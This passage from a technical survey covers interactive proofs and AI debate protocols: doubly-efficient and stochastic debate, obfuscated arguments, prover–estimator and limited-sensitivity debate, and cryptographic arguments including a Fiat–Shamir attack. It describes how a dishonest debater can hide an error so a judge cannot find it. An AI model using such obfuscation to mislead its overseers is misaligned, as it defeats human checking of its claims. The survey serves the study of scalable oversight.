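3. The prover sends Wᵢ₊₁ along the line through b\* and c\*, as a polynomial in one variable. The verifier checks it against the two stated values and picks a random point on the line. This leaves one claim about Wᵢ₊₁.

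The third step resembles how Lund and colleagues merged claims about permanents. After the last layer, the verifier evaluates the polynomial for the inputs on its own.

For example, a server claims that 3·2 + 1·4 = 10. The circuit has one layer with two products and an addition on top. Let U be the polynomial for the products, so U(0) = 6 and U(1) = 4, and let X be the polynomial for the four inputs. Since the first product always takes the first two inputs and the second takes the other two, sum-check only has to add up over the products, and the second and third steps above become one. Modulo 101, a run might look like this:

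| Step | Prover sends | Verifier's check | Challenge | New claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From output to products | 6 − 2Z | 6 + 4 = 10 | Z = 5 | U(5) = −4 |
| From products to inputs | (9P − 4)(3 − 2P)(2 + 2P) | −24 + 20 = −4 | P = 7 | −10,384, or 19 modulo 101 |
| Merging two claims about inputs | −11 + 27R | 59·(−11)·16 = −10,384 | R = 3 | X(7, 3) = 70 |

The factor 9P − 4 appears because U(5) equals −4 times the first product plus 5 times the second, and 9P − 4 equals −4 at P = 0 and 5 at P = 1. Finally, the verifier calculates X(7, 3) from the inputs as 12·3 − 18·2 − 14·1 + 21·4 = 70 and accepts. The three polynomials have degrees 1, 3 and 1, so a server that claimed any other result would go undetected with probability at most 5/101.

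Checking a sum this small with the protocol wastes time, but the protocol is useful for large circuits. For a circuit with 20 layers of about a million (2²⁰) gates each, the verifier sends 41 challenges per layer, or 820 in total, and in a field of size 2⁶¹ the soundness error is below 10⁻¹⁵. The prover evaluates the circuit once and then adds up terms for pairs of gates in neighbouring layers, not for all possible inputs.

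### Shallow circuits and small memory

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a circuit with G gates, depth D and n inputs has a public-coin protocol in which the honest prover runs in time polynomial in G. The verifier's running time is n multiplied by a polynomial in D and log G. The verifier always accepts a true claim from the honest prover.

The savings therefore depend on the circuit being shallow. If the same 21 million gates form a single chain, each waiting for the one before, the verifier has to process 21 million layers and might as well run the computation itself. Shallow circuits correspond to computations that many processors could finish quickly in parallel. The wiring must also follow a simple rule, because reading a description of every gate would take the verifier too long. Goldwasser and colleagues require that a machine with memory of order log G can generate the circuit.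 For irregular circuits, the verifier can do the slow work of reading the wiring once, in advance.

*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) calls the protocol the foundation of the most recent systems for checking outsourced computations.

Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum found doubly-efficient proofs for polynomial-time computations that use little memory, even if they are deep. In Goldreich's account, the memory S must be below √n, and for any constant δ > 0 the verifier's time is about n + S²·n^δ, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million-bit input with S = 500 and δ = 0.1, both terms are about a million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who compare this result with debate, omit the factor n^δ. The number of rounds is constant for each δ but grows at least exponentially in 1/δ. Neither of the two results implies the other, and whether S² can be reduced to S remains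 open.

Polynomial-time problems that need much more than almost-linear memory have no doubly-efficient proof with a single prover. This is because a machine can explore all possible conversations with an almost-linear-time verifier using almost-linear memory, as in the proof that IP lies in PSPACE.

### Debaters with limited time

Brown-Cohen and colleagues applied the idea of an efficient honest prover to debate in 2023. In earlier theorems, the honest debater had unlimited computing power, so a protocol could require it to search through every possible solution to win. They also count how often the verifier consults people.

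Legal drafting is one of their examples, because a few words can change what a law does. The companion post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes how Robert Moses drafted New York state laws that gave him enormous power without the legislators noticing. Knowledgeable lawyers would have to check every line of a law drafted by an AI system before people could trust it. In a debate, a second system with equal legal skill would look for the dangerous phrase, and people would judge only that phrase.

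A (P, Q, q)-debate protocol consists of two honest debaters A and B, which run in time P, and a verifier V, which runs in time Q and makes at most q queries to the oracle. As in the section on debate, completeness means that V accepts a true claim with probability at least c if A is honest, and soundness means that V accepts a false claim with probability at most s if B is honest, where c > 1/2 > s. Both conditions must hold even if the opponent has unlimited computing power.

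The protocol is doubly efficient if P is polynomial in the input length n, Q is at most linear in n and in the length of an oracle question, and q is much smaller than n, ideally constant. This definition formalizes the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, since it requires an honest debater with limited time to beat a liar with unlimited time.

The verifier and both debaters may consult the oracle. Real people answer the verifier's queries, while a debater predicts what people would say, and these predictions don't count towards q. After training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would keep running the debate without any people, and trust A's output unless B points out a flaw.

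### When people always give the same answer

Let M be a computation that takes T steps, uses S bits of memory and may consult the oracle. Alice claims that M outputs "yes". In the first protocol, which is the halving method from the section on debate, Alice states the contents of M's memory at each midpoint. The verifier checks the one remaining step and asks people at most one question.

An honest Alice runs M once. An honest Bob reruns the first half of the disputed stretch in each round. If he gets the same result as Alice, the error must be in the second half. His reruns take T/2 + T/4 + … steps, which is less than T. The theorem's time bounds, which include bookkeeping, are of order T log T for the honest debaters and S log T for the verifier.

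For a program that runs for a million steps in 1,000 bits of memory, the verifier reads about 20,000 bits in 20 rounds, and each honest debater simulates about a million steps. The prover in Shamir's protocol would need at least 2^20,000 steps.

With cross-examination, the verifier's time no longer depends on M's memory. As in the earlier debate about a circuit, Alice writes out every step, Bob points to a wrong step, and the verifier reads only the parts of the transcript relevant to that step.

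| Protocol | Honest side's time | Verifier's time | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-by-layer proof | Polynomial in G | n · (polynomial in D and log G) | Shallow circuit, regular wiring, no oracle |
| Small-memory proof | Polynomial in n | n + S²·n^δ | S below √n, no oracle |
| Debate by halving | T log T | S log T | Honest debater on the side that is right |
| Debate with cross-examination | T log T | l log T, for oracle questions of l bits | Same, plus selective reading |

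A query here is one human judgement, possibly about several pages of text, whereas in the debate query complexity of Brown-Cohen and colleagues it is a single bit.

The theorems also cover the tasks from the section on Arthur–Merlin protocols, in which Alice proposes a plan and justifies it. But the bound on her running time doesn't include the time it takes to find the plan.

### When people disagree

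Asked whether a study has a clear methodological flaw, some reviewers will say yes and others no. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat each answer as random, as if the verifier put the question to a randomly chosen person. As in the debate about a simulation that involves chance, Alice could then choose answers that are plausible one by one but not together. To prevent this, the next protocol leaves each answer to chance. In every step:

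1. Alice states a probability p that the next bit of the transcript is 1, given the transcript so far.
2. Alice asks an isolated copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks an isolated copy of Alice for another.
3. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part. If the result is at most p, the next bit is 1, and otherwise it is 0.
4. Bob may abort the debate. If he does, the verifier puts this one question to many people and compares the share who say yes with p. If the two are too far apart, Bob wins, and if not, Alice wins.

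If Bob never aborts, the last bit of the transcript decides the debate.

Suppose Alice says that 75% of people would find a flaw in a study, and the copies choose 0.62 and 0.57. The sum is 1.19, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.19. This is below 0.75, so the transcript records a flaw. The result is uniformly random as long as one of the numbers is uniformly random and the other doesn't depend on it. Without isolated copies, whoever chose second could pick a number that gave the desired answer.

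Bob can't detect very small errors in p, and such errors might add up over T steps. The theorem therefore requires M to be K-Lipschitz. This means that if the probabilities of the oracle's answers all change by at most ε, the probability that M outputs "yes" changes by less than K·ε.

In the conference version of the paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a population survey. A slight shift in each person's probability of saying yes barely changes the average answer, but it can greatly change the probability that the number of yes answers is odd. Suppose 1,000 people are all certain to say no, so the number of yes answers is even. If each instead says yes with probability 0.1%, the number is odd with probability 43.2%, so K is at least 432. If the computation asks one randomly chosen person and repeats the answer, K is about 1. For a computation of T steps, K is at most roughly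 T.

### Twenty million judgments

The protocol sets d = ⌈150K⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, and has the verifier collect 192·d²·log 100 answers after an abort. The 2023 version and the conference version give the same constants. The logarithm must be natural, because the proof inserts this number into a bound of the form e^(−x). With K = 1 and d = 150, the verifier needs

192 · 150² · ln 100 ≈ 19.9 million answers.

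All of them are answers to the same question. For K = 2, the number is about 80 million.

It is so large because the tolerances are tight. At K = 1, Bob wins if the share who say yes differs from Alice's p by 1/600 or more. If she says 75%, the share must be between about 74.83% and 75.17% for her estimate to stand. An honest Bob aborts only if his estimate differs from hers by at least 1/300, so the verifier is very likely to agree with him. The remaining errors have the same effect as running M with an oracle whose probabilities are off by less than 1/d. By the Lipschitz condition, this changes the final probability by less than K/d, which is at most 1/150. This change and the sampling errors weaken M's guarantees from completeness 2/3 and soundness error 1/3 to completeness 3/5 and soundness error 2/5.

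A better proof, using Hoeffding's inequality, gives the same guarantees with a sixth of the answers, about 3.3 million. However, any method needs on the order of 600², or 360,000, answers to distinguish shares that differ by 1/600, so large savings would require looser tolerances.

"A constant number of queries" therefore means only that the number doesn't grow with T. The deterministic protocol uses one query, and the stochastic protocol uses about 20 million whether the review has a thousand steps or a trillion. Running M once takes at most T judgments, so with these constants the debate saves human effort only if the review would take more than 20 million judgments. If K is as large as √T, the debate saves nothing however long the review is, because the number of answers grows with K². By the formula from the section on repetition, reducing the error to one in a million takes 691 debates,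 which require 13.7 billion answers if Bob aborts each time.

The honest debaters also have to sample. For K = 1 and a million steps, each draws about 80 million predicted answers per step. The work is polynomial, but each debater needs about 8 × 10¹³ predictions for the whole debate. A model that could output the probability directly would avoid this sampling, but its estimate would still have to be within 1/1,200 of the true value.

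*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* contains a machine-checked proof of this theorem in Lean 4. The proof covers correctness and the number of oracle queries, but not the other running-time bounds, and it replaces the random numbers from the isolated copies with outside randomness. Its constants differ from the paper's, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust the formal version when in doubt. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, explains that "soundness 3/5" in the formal version is the honest debater's probability of success. It corresponds to a soundness error of 2/5.

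### Reasoning that people could check

The main limitation, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, is that the debaters must be able to write out their reasoning so that people could, with enough time, check every step. The theorems reduce how much of this checking people actually do, but they don't help if no such written version exists.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* partly answers this worry. If any computation can be simulated on a standard machine with at most a polynomial slowdown, a version that people can check should be only polynomially longer than the AI system's own computation. But a polynomial increase can still be far too large. If the checkable version squares the number of steps, a million steps become a trillion, and the honest debater must carry out all of them. For instance, a model might have learned a quick rule of thumb whose full justification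 is as long as its training data.

The theorems also assume that the debaters can predict human judgement very accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether approximate predictions suffice, and whether debate can work when people answer some questions wrongly. The stochastic protocol handles disagreement between people, but not a mistake that most of them share. If 75% of reviewers overlook a flaw, an honest Alice has to predict that only 25% will report it.

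The debaters could avoid writing out a trillion steps by expanding only the step that Bob disputes. This works if Bob can tell which step is wrong, but the next section describes arguments in which neither debater can tell.

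## Obfuscated arguments and stable decompositions

In the debates described so far, Bob refutes a false claim by following the error down to a single step. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that people playing the dishonest side could often prevent this by building obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters knew there was an error but neither knew where it was.

### An error that neither side can find

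The simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A fast test shows that it is not prime, but nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater who claims that it is prime can pick a number X and split the claim into two statements, that it has no factor between 1 and X and that it has none from X up to its square root. One of these statements is false. An honest debater who could always tell which one is false could factor the number by halving the range about 1,000 times.

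The honest side can prove that the test is reliable, but the dishonest side can reply that some step of the proof must be wrong and that it can't tell which. A judge can't easily tell whether this reply is right, because every step of an honest argument passes inspection, and so does nearly every step of a dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because an honest debater might persuade the judge that a mistake in the proof would be easy to find, whereas a factor would not. They were more worried about their physics questions. For all of these, they could construct obfuscated arguments that they couldn't tell apart from honest ones. To do this, the dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the dishonest answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if that answer is wrong. The debater then argues that the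 subclaim is true and that it implies the answer. The error is in one of these two parts, and repeating the procedure hides it further.

Length doesn't distinguish dishonest arguments from honest ones, because honest arguments can be long too. Two honest arguments had about 30 nodes each with less than half of the argument written out. The debaters' probabilities for the final statements differed by at most a few percentage points, so the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side.

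### Why the 2018 theorem misses the problem

In the quantifier game behind the original debate theorem, Bob has to choose values that keep the remaining formula false. To find such a value, he must decide whether a formula with one quantifier fewer is true, which is nearly as hard as the original question. The theorem assumes he has unlimited computing power, so he can always do this, just as he could factor RSA-2048. With limited time, he may be unable to answer a challenge that takes Alice little computation to pose.

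Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters run in polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA, roughly those with an argument that the debaters could check in full themselves. Doubly-efficient debate works within this limit by requiring a complete written argument.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* models the problem with a second oracle, which represents the debaters' own rules of thumb and may answer "I don't know". Suppose an AI system's reasoning takes 1,000 steps, each of which expands into 1,000 steps that people can judge. The full argument has a million steps, but if Bob can point to the faulty step among the original 1,000, Alice has to write out only those 1,000 and the 1,000 that the faulty one expands into. But if the second oracle answers "I don't know" about every original step, Alice can make up all 1,000 answers, with one mistake among them,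 and Bob may have to expand every step to find it.

One possible remedy is to let Bob test whether Alice can solve the kind of problem she relies on. He could multiply two secret primes, give her the product, and ask which range contains the smaller prime. He knows the answer because he chose the primes. The post reports that this idea works in some cases and fails in others.

### Prover–estimator debate

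*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. One of the requirements it lists is a protocol without obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) propose such a protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Bob only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than find the error, and Alice has to show where his estimates are wrong.

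1. Alice answers the original question with yes or no. Bob states a probability p that the answer is yes, and a random draw with this probability produces a yes or a no. Alice gets a small reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether p is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, which may depend on how the earlier ones turned out.
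4. A trusted source of randomness draws "true" or "false" for each subclaim from Bob's probabilities, and an agreed rule combines the results into a verdict of 1 or 0 on the claim. If Alice said "too low", she gains the verdict minus p. If she said "too high", she gains p minus the verdict. Bob's gain is the opposite of hers.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate continues from step 2 with Bob's estimate for it as the new p.
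6. After d rounds of splitting, people judge the remaining claim, and their judgement takes the place of the verdict in step 4.

The stakes rise by a constant factor in each round. The dependence in step 3 matters when Bob knows there is exactly one error. Suppose Alice splits the range of possible factors into ten parts and claims that none contains a factor. If Bob gave each part a 10% chance of containing one, independently of the others, his estimates would imply a 35% chance that the number is prime. He can instead give a probability of 1/10 for the first part, 1/9 for the second if the first has no factor, and so on, up to 1 for the last. The draw then always produces exactly one factor, which agrees with his estimate that the number is not prime.

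If Alice can only guess where the factor is, she can't expect to gain by challenging these estimates. Suppose she picks a part and says that Bob's 90% for "no factor here" is too low. Nine times out of ten she is right and gains 0.1, and once in ten she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing.

### Stability and the two theorems

Alice also needs protection, because Bob could defeat a true claim by casting a little doubt on every subclaim. The protocol therefore requires arguments that don't depend on small changes in probability. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, whenever Bob's overall probability for each subclaim is within e of the truth, the probability of a wrong verdict on the main claim is at most ρ·e. In the original version of the paper, the error on the main claim had to be smaller than the errors on its subclaims. The revision of July 2026, which corrects a mistake in the main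 theorem, allows the error to grow by a factor of ρ, and the stakes rise by the same factor in each round.

In an example with ρ = 4 and d = 3, the first reward is worth 1/256, the three rounds 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, and the final judgement 1. Alice's claim is true, but Bob rates it at 20%, which gains him 0.8/256, or about 0.003. To stay consistent, he must be wrong by at least 20 percentage points about some subclaim, and Alice continues with that one. In the next two rounds he can reduce his error to 5 points and then to 1.25. He then loses 0.0125 at the human judgement, four times what he gained. If he rates the subclaims accurately in an earlier round, he loses the same amount in that round.

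The completeness theorem guarantees that if a stable decomposition exists and Alice can correctly answer every subclaim in it, she can secure an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob, however powerful.

The soundness theorem concerns questions x drawn from a fixed distribution. For every strategy of Alice's, there is a strategy for Bob that limits her average reward to

Pr[Alice's answer is right]/ρ^(d+1) + η,

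where η is a small error term. This holds even if her decompositions are unstable and nobody can solve the subclaims. If she answers 80% of questions correctly, she therefore earns at most about 80% of what an always truthful Alice can secure, provided η is small enough.

To prove that such a Bob exists, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with uniform estimates and look for a small test, built from Alice's strategy, that can distinguish the estimates from the true answers on average. If there is one, they shift the estimates to make the test fail, then look for another. A standard result about gradient descent limits how many shifts they need. Bob's strategy is the record of these shifts, so running it takes little more computation than repeated calls to Alice's strategy.

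"Little more" can still be a lot, because the construction's running time grows at least as fast as 2^(2q), which is about a million for ten subclaims. A smaller η increases it further. The construction also can't be run, because each shift requires the true answers. The theorem shows that a good Bob exists, but training would have to find him some other way. AISI suspects that the exponential running time is unavoidable without further assumptions.

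Because Bob's strategy is built from Alice's, honesty is guaranteed only in a Stackelberg equilibrium, where Alice commits to the strategy that does best for her given that Bob will then choose his best reply to it. If all but a very small share of questions have stable decompositions that Alice can handle, she answers less than a fraction 5ε of questions wrongly in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium, where ε is an accuracy parameter. To approximate this equilibrium in training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice.

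### Has the problem gone away?

Beth Barnes, who described the problem in 2020, commented on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, the announcement by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025). She praised the technical work but found the paper's title somewhat misleading. In her view, the result should not be "a substantial update about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem" for methods that break questions into parts. A judge could always have protected against false claims by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty was doing this without also rejecting honest arguments that are long and fragile, and she doesn't think the protocol solves the examples from the original 2020 post.

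Irving agreed with her comment. The announcement says that the paper doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments. The authors hold that stability is necessary for usefulness but not for safety. If Alice knows the right answer but has no stable argument for it, she may not earn the reward for giving it, but she still can't gain reward by making a false claim. Her average reward would then stay low, so developers would know that training had not worked.

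This separation is less clear when Alice uses voting to make an argument stable. If three pieces of evidence are independent and each has a 10% chance of being misleading, the chance that most of them are misleading is 2.8%. If all three come from one source, so that either all or none are misleading, the chance is still 10%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that safety then depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol doesn't check.

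The requirement that Alice can answer every subclaim is also necessary. Irving points out that without it, one could rewrite any problem as a polynomial over a finite field, as in sum-check, where a single error shows up almost everywhere. Every claim would then have plenty of evidence, but no debater could compute it. He adds that the two debaters need similar abilities, since a much stronger Alice could steer through her own argument in ways that Bob can't counter.

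Barnes's objection seems right about the original problem. The protocol stops Alice from benefiting from confusion, but many true claims rest on arguments in which every step matters, and these claims still take a lot of work to defend.

### Limiting how sensitive an argument may be

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. Suppose Alice's claim is true if a majority of the published papers on a topic support it, and she says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers support it, so she must be lying about at least a sixth of all papers. These lies are among the two thirds that she listed as supporting. If Bob picks one of those at random, he hits a lie with probability at least

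(1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4.

Bob doesn't need to know which papers she lied about. If she instead says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, one lie is enough to change the majority, and Bob has only a 1/50 chance of finding it by checking one of the 50 at random. He would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The new protocol lets him win immediately by showing that an argument is this sensitive.

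Fractional block sensitivity measures this for any rule that combines answers to subclaims. A set of subclaims is sensitive if changing Alice's answers to all of them would change the verdict. Each subclaim gets a weight of zero or more, chosen so that the weights in every sensitive set add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight. If Bob picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, the chance that it belongs to any given sensitive set is at least 1 divided by the total.

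Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support the claim. Every sensitive set then contains at least 17 of those 66, so a weight of 1/17 on each is enough, and the sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9. If she says that only 50 of the 99 support it, the sensitivity is 50. For an argument with q steps that must all be correct, it is q. This sensitivity is the same ρ as in the revised stability condition.

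Each round of the protocol goes as follows:

1. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims and answers each of them. The answers must imply what she said about the claim.
2. Bob calculates the sensitivity. If it exceeds an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random according to the weights, and they continue with that one.

After d rounds, people judge the last subclaim, and Alice wins if they agree with her answer. If her original answer was wrong, at least one answer in each round must be wrong too, and Bob follows a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ per round. He therefore catches her with probability at least ρ^(−d). An honest Alice with a suitable decomposition never loses, so a single loss is enough to reject her claim.

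With ρ = 4, d = 5 and 99 subclaims per claim, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/1,024. Catching it with 99% probability takes 4,714 debates, each with one human judgement. The full tree has about 9.5 billion final subclaims. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgement, but the debaters would have to work through the whole tree. If every subclaim had to be true, ρ would be 99, and the new protocol would save nothing.

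Bob does not need to know which answers are wrong, so a trusted program could play his part. This makes the protocol similar to the single-prover proofs for robust computations. Li and colleagues show that robustness to a fraction ε of wrong answers implies sensitivity of at most order 1/ε.

They also prove that no protocol that learns about human judgement only by asking questions can do much better. Suppose every split in the tree has sensitivity at least ρ, and all the final questions are different. If Bob and the judge together ask m of them, some set of answers would change the overall result, but they examine it with probability at most m/ρ^d. To be right with probability at least 2/3, they must ask at least ρ^d/3 questions, or 342 in the example. This count includes questions that Bob answers by predicting human judgement, so better predictions alone don't reduce the number required.

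Li and colleagues see two possible ways around the barrier. One is to exploit Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, and the other is to use some structure in human judgement. They doubt that anyone could open up human judgement the way the proof of IP = PSPACE opens up a formula.

### Which guarantee does a paper state?

The two protocols handle the same kind of problem but offer different kinds of soundness. In prover–estimator debate, every Alice has a Bob who limits her reward, but he may be a different Bob for each Alice. Rock-paper-scissors is similar, since every move has a reply that beats it but no move beats all the others. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, the same Bob works against every Alice. A strategy is called dominant if it does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the opponent does.

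| Protocol | Questions covered | Bob's honest strategy | Computing power that honest Bob needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Every question | Same against every Alice | Unlimited |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Every question | Same against every Alice | Enough to check the full argument |
| Prover–estimator debate | Average over a distribution | Depends on Alice's strategy | More than Alice, by a bounded factor |
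| Debate with limited sensitivity | Every question | Same against every Alice | Enough to calculate the sensitivity and repeat the debate about ρ^d times |

You can tell which kind a paper offers by checking whether its soundness condition fixes B before or after A. For example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' work on how few bits a judge must read fixes the honest strategy first and requires it to win against any opponent. A paper can also mix the two kinds. In prover–estimator debate, a single honest Alice succeeds against every Bob, while Bob's strategy depends on his opponent.

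The prover–estimator theorem shows that every equilibrium is honest, but only among equilibria in which Alice leads. A theorem showing only that honest play is one equilibrium would leave open the possibility that training settles on a dishonest one.

The other clue is what the probability or average covers. If it covers only the coin tosses, as in an interactive proof, the guarantee holds for each question separately. If the question x is also random, as in "x ∼ μ", the guarantee is an average over the distribution μ. Alice could then be right on 99% of questions but wrong on every question of some rare type, and repeating the debate on those questions would not help.

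## Statistical and computational soundness

Soundness conditions also differ in which cheating provers they cover. The definition of an interactive proof covers all of them. Cryptographers call this statistical soundness, because it depends only on the probabilities of the verifier's coin tosses. Computational soundness covers only provers too weak to break a stated assumption, such as that nobody can feasibly invert a certain function. Of the four protocols that Chen and colleagues propose for computations with an oracle, two are statistically sound and two are only computationally sound.

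### Proofs and arguments

A cryptographic assumption comes with a security parameter κ, a number that sets the length of keys or hashes. As κ grows, the honest parties' work should grow slowly and the cost of the cheapest attack quickly. Suppose the assumption implies that every attack takes more than t(κ) steps. A protocol is then computationally sound with error s if, for every x not in L and every strategy P\* that takes at most t(κ) steps,

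Pr[V accepts x after talking to P\*] ≤ s.

Textbooks usually let P\* take any polynomial number of steps in κ and require the bound only for large κ.

Statistical soundness means that when a claim is false, most of the verifier's challenges have no answer the verifier would accept. Computational soundness allows acceptable answers to exist for every challenge, as long as no prover within the computational limit can find them.

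Gilles Brassard, David Chaum and Claude Crépeau introduced computationally sound protocols in *Minimum Disclosure Proofs of Knowledge* (1988). They accepted weaker soundness in return for stronger privacy. The verifier learns nothing about the prover's secret witness, even with unlimited computing power. Cryptographers now call a computationally sound protocol an "argument" and reserve "proof" for statistical soundness. In debate papers, an argument is something a debater puts forward, so calling the protocol a "cryptographic argument" avoids confusion.

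### Kilian's protocol

A verifier can check a PCP by reading it at a few random places, but the PCP is too long to send. If the prover kept it and only answered questions about it, the prover could invent each answer to suit the question. Joe Kilian's 1992 protocol prevents this by making the prover commit to the whole PCP before it sees the questions. EPFL's online course presents the protocol as a combination of a PCP and a collision-resistant hash function.

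Let h be a hash function that turns 512 bits into 256. A collision is a pair of different inputs with the same output. Collisions must exist, because there are on average 2²⁵⁶ inputs for each output, but h is collision-resistant if nobody can feasibly find one. The obvious attack is to hash random inputs until two outputs match. Since m inputs form about m²/2 pairs, this takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts.

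To commit to four symbols a, b, c and d, the prover computes u = h(a, b) and v = h(c, d), and then sends only the root, h(u, v). To reveal c later, the prover sends c together with d and u. The verifier computes h(u, h(c, d)) and compares it with the root. A longer text needs more layers, and the structure is called a hash tree. The protocol runs as follows:

1. The verifier picks h at random from a family of hash functions and sends it to the prover.
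2. The prover writes the PCP, builds a hash tree over it and sends the root.
3. The verifier tosses the coins for the PCP check and sends them. They determine which positions it will read.
4. The prover sends the symbols at these positions, each with the neighbouring hashes on its path to the root.
5. The verifier recomputes every path. It accepts if all of them lead to the root and the symbols pass the PCP check.

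The verifier picks h in step 1 because a prover's program could already contain a collision for a fixed function. In practice, developers use a fixed function and assume that nobody knows a collision for it.

For a PCP of 2³⁰ bits, each opened position comes with 30 hashes of 32 bytes, or 960 bytes. If the verifier reads 400 positions, the prover sends about 384 kilobytes instead of 134 megabytes. For a PCP of 2⁴⁰ bits, the prover sends 512 kilobytes instead of 137 gigabytes.

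Suppose a cheating prover gets a false claim accepted much more often than the PCP's soundness error allows. We can run its program until it sends the root, save its state, and try many different coin strings from that point, recording every symbol it reveals. If it never gave two values for the same position, the record would be a fixed PCP that passes too often, which the soundness of the PCP rules out. So it must sometimes open one position in two ways. Both paths end at the same root, and somewhere along them two different inputs to h have the same output. The cheating prover's program has thus found a collision. (Here rewinding is only a step in the proof, whereas in the protocol of Guan and colleagues the verifier actually does it.)

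A prover that could find collisions with contents of its choice could prepare two values for many positions and pick between them after seeing the question. A prover with unlimited computing power could open any position to any value, which would make the commitment worthless. For example, if the PCP check consisted of picking a clause of a 3-SAT formula, the prover could invent values that satisfy whichever clause came up, since every clause is satisfiable by itself.

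Repetition does not protect against this, because a prover that can break h passes every run. Even against weaker provers, repetition is less dependable than before. Mihir Bellare, Russell Impagliazzo and Moni Naor showed in 1997 that running a computationally sound protocol many times in parallel may fail to reduce its error if the protocol has four or more messages and the verifier keeps secrets.

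### What the weaker guarantee buys

Kilian's protocol gives a very short proof of any NP statement. EPFL's course includes a PCP for T-step computations with a witness. The honest prover runs in time polynomial in T, and the verifier runs in time polynomial in n and log T. Adding a hash tree lets the verifier check a long computation in almost the same time as a short one. Unlike the doubly-efficient proofs in the section on efficient provers, this doesn't require the computation to be shallow or use little memory.

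Statistical soundness probably can't match this. The same course shows that if the prover in a public-coin interactive proof sends c bits in total, a randomized machine can decide the language without the prover in time exponential in c. If (log n)² bits were enough for every language in NP, each would have an algorithm that takes roughly n^(log n) steps, which hardly anyone expects.

The machine in this theorem estimates how often the best possible prover would succeed. For Kilian's protocol, that estimate can't be used to distinguish true claims from false ones, because the best possible prover can find hash collisions and succeed with false claims too.

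### Removing the interaction

In Kilian's protocol, the verifier has to take part so that it can toss its coins. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir (1986) removed this requirement for public-coin protocols by having the prover compute each challenge as a hash of the claim and all messages so far. For example, in sum-check the prover writes down its first polynomial g₁, and the hash of the claim and g₁ gives the first challenge r₁. The result is a single file that anybody can check by recomputing the hashes. Silvio Micali applied this method to Kilian's protocol. Chen and colleagues note that the descendants of Kilian's and Micali's protocols, known as SNARGs or SNARKs, are already widely used. Their main application is in blockchains.

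When a hash replaces the verifier's random challenges, even a statistically sound proof becomes a cryptographic argument, because the prover can retry in private. The sum-check prover who falsely claimed five satisfying assignments sent a first polynomial that agreed with the true one at only two of the 101 possible challenges. But thousands of other false polynomials would also pass the first check and agree with the true one at two points. The prover can hash these polynomials one after another until the resulting challenge is a point where the hashed polynomial agrees with the true one, which takes about 50 attempts.

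An error of 2⁻⁴⁰ is tiny if the prover has only one attempt with a verifier. But a computer that tests a billion hashes a second could make 2⁴⁰ attempts in about 18 minutes. This is why Flock, the proof system that Guan and colleagues used for comparison, aims by default to make cheating take about 2¹²⁸ steps per round.

Retrying is the only useful attack if the hash function behaves like a random oracle, that is, if its outputs are independent random strings that a party can learn only by querying it. A real hash function is a program, so other programs can include it. Cryptographers had long known of protocols for which this makes Fiat–Shamir fail with any real hash function, but they had designed those protocols for that purpose.

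In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov found such a failure in a protocol that people use. *How to Prove False Statements* attacks a cryptographic argument built on the layer-by-layer protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. In simplified form, the prover commits to a secret input and claims that a program outputs 0 and 0 on it. The verifier checks the outputs a and b only through the polynomial

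(1 − r)·a + r·b

at the challenge r, which comes from hashing the commitment. The attacker picks a program that contains the hash function. It works out from its own input which r the hash will produce, and outputs a = r and b = r − 1. The polynomial is then (1 − r)·r + r·(r − 1) = 0, just as it would be for two zeros. If r = 5, for example, the outputs are 5 and 4, and −4·5 + 5·4 = 0. The claim is false for every input, but the verifier can't tell, and the attacker can follow the protocol honestly from then on.

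They also showed that any program can be rewritten, without changing what it computes, so that an accepting proof exists for any output the attacker chooses. Security therefore depends on how the program is written as well as on what it computes.

The attack needs a program that can compute the hash, so a hash function too complex for the permitted programs would block it. It doesn't work against the interactive protocol, where the verifier tosses its coins only after the prover has committed. It is also impossible with a true random oracle, because the layer-by-layer protocol can't handle a program that queries a black box. The proof of security in the idealised model therefore didn't cover this case.

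### Soundness from one-way functions alone

A cryptographic argument is safer if it assumes less. The existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, is close to the weakest assumption that cryptography can start from. Collision-resistant hash functions imply one-way functions, but nobody knows how to build such hash functions from an arbitrary one-way function.

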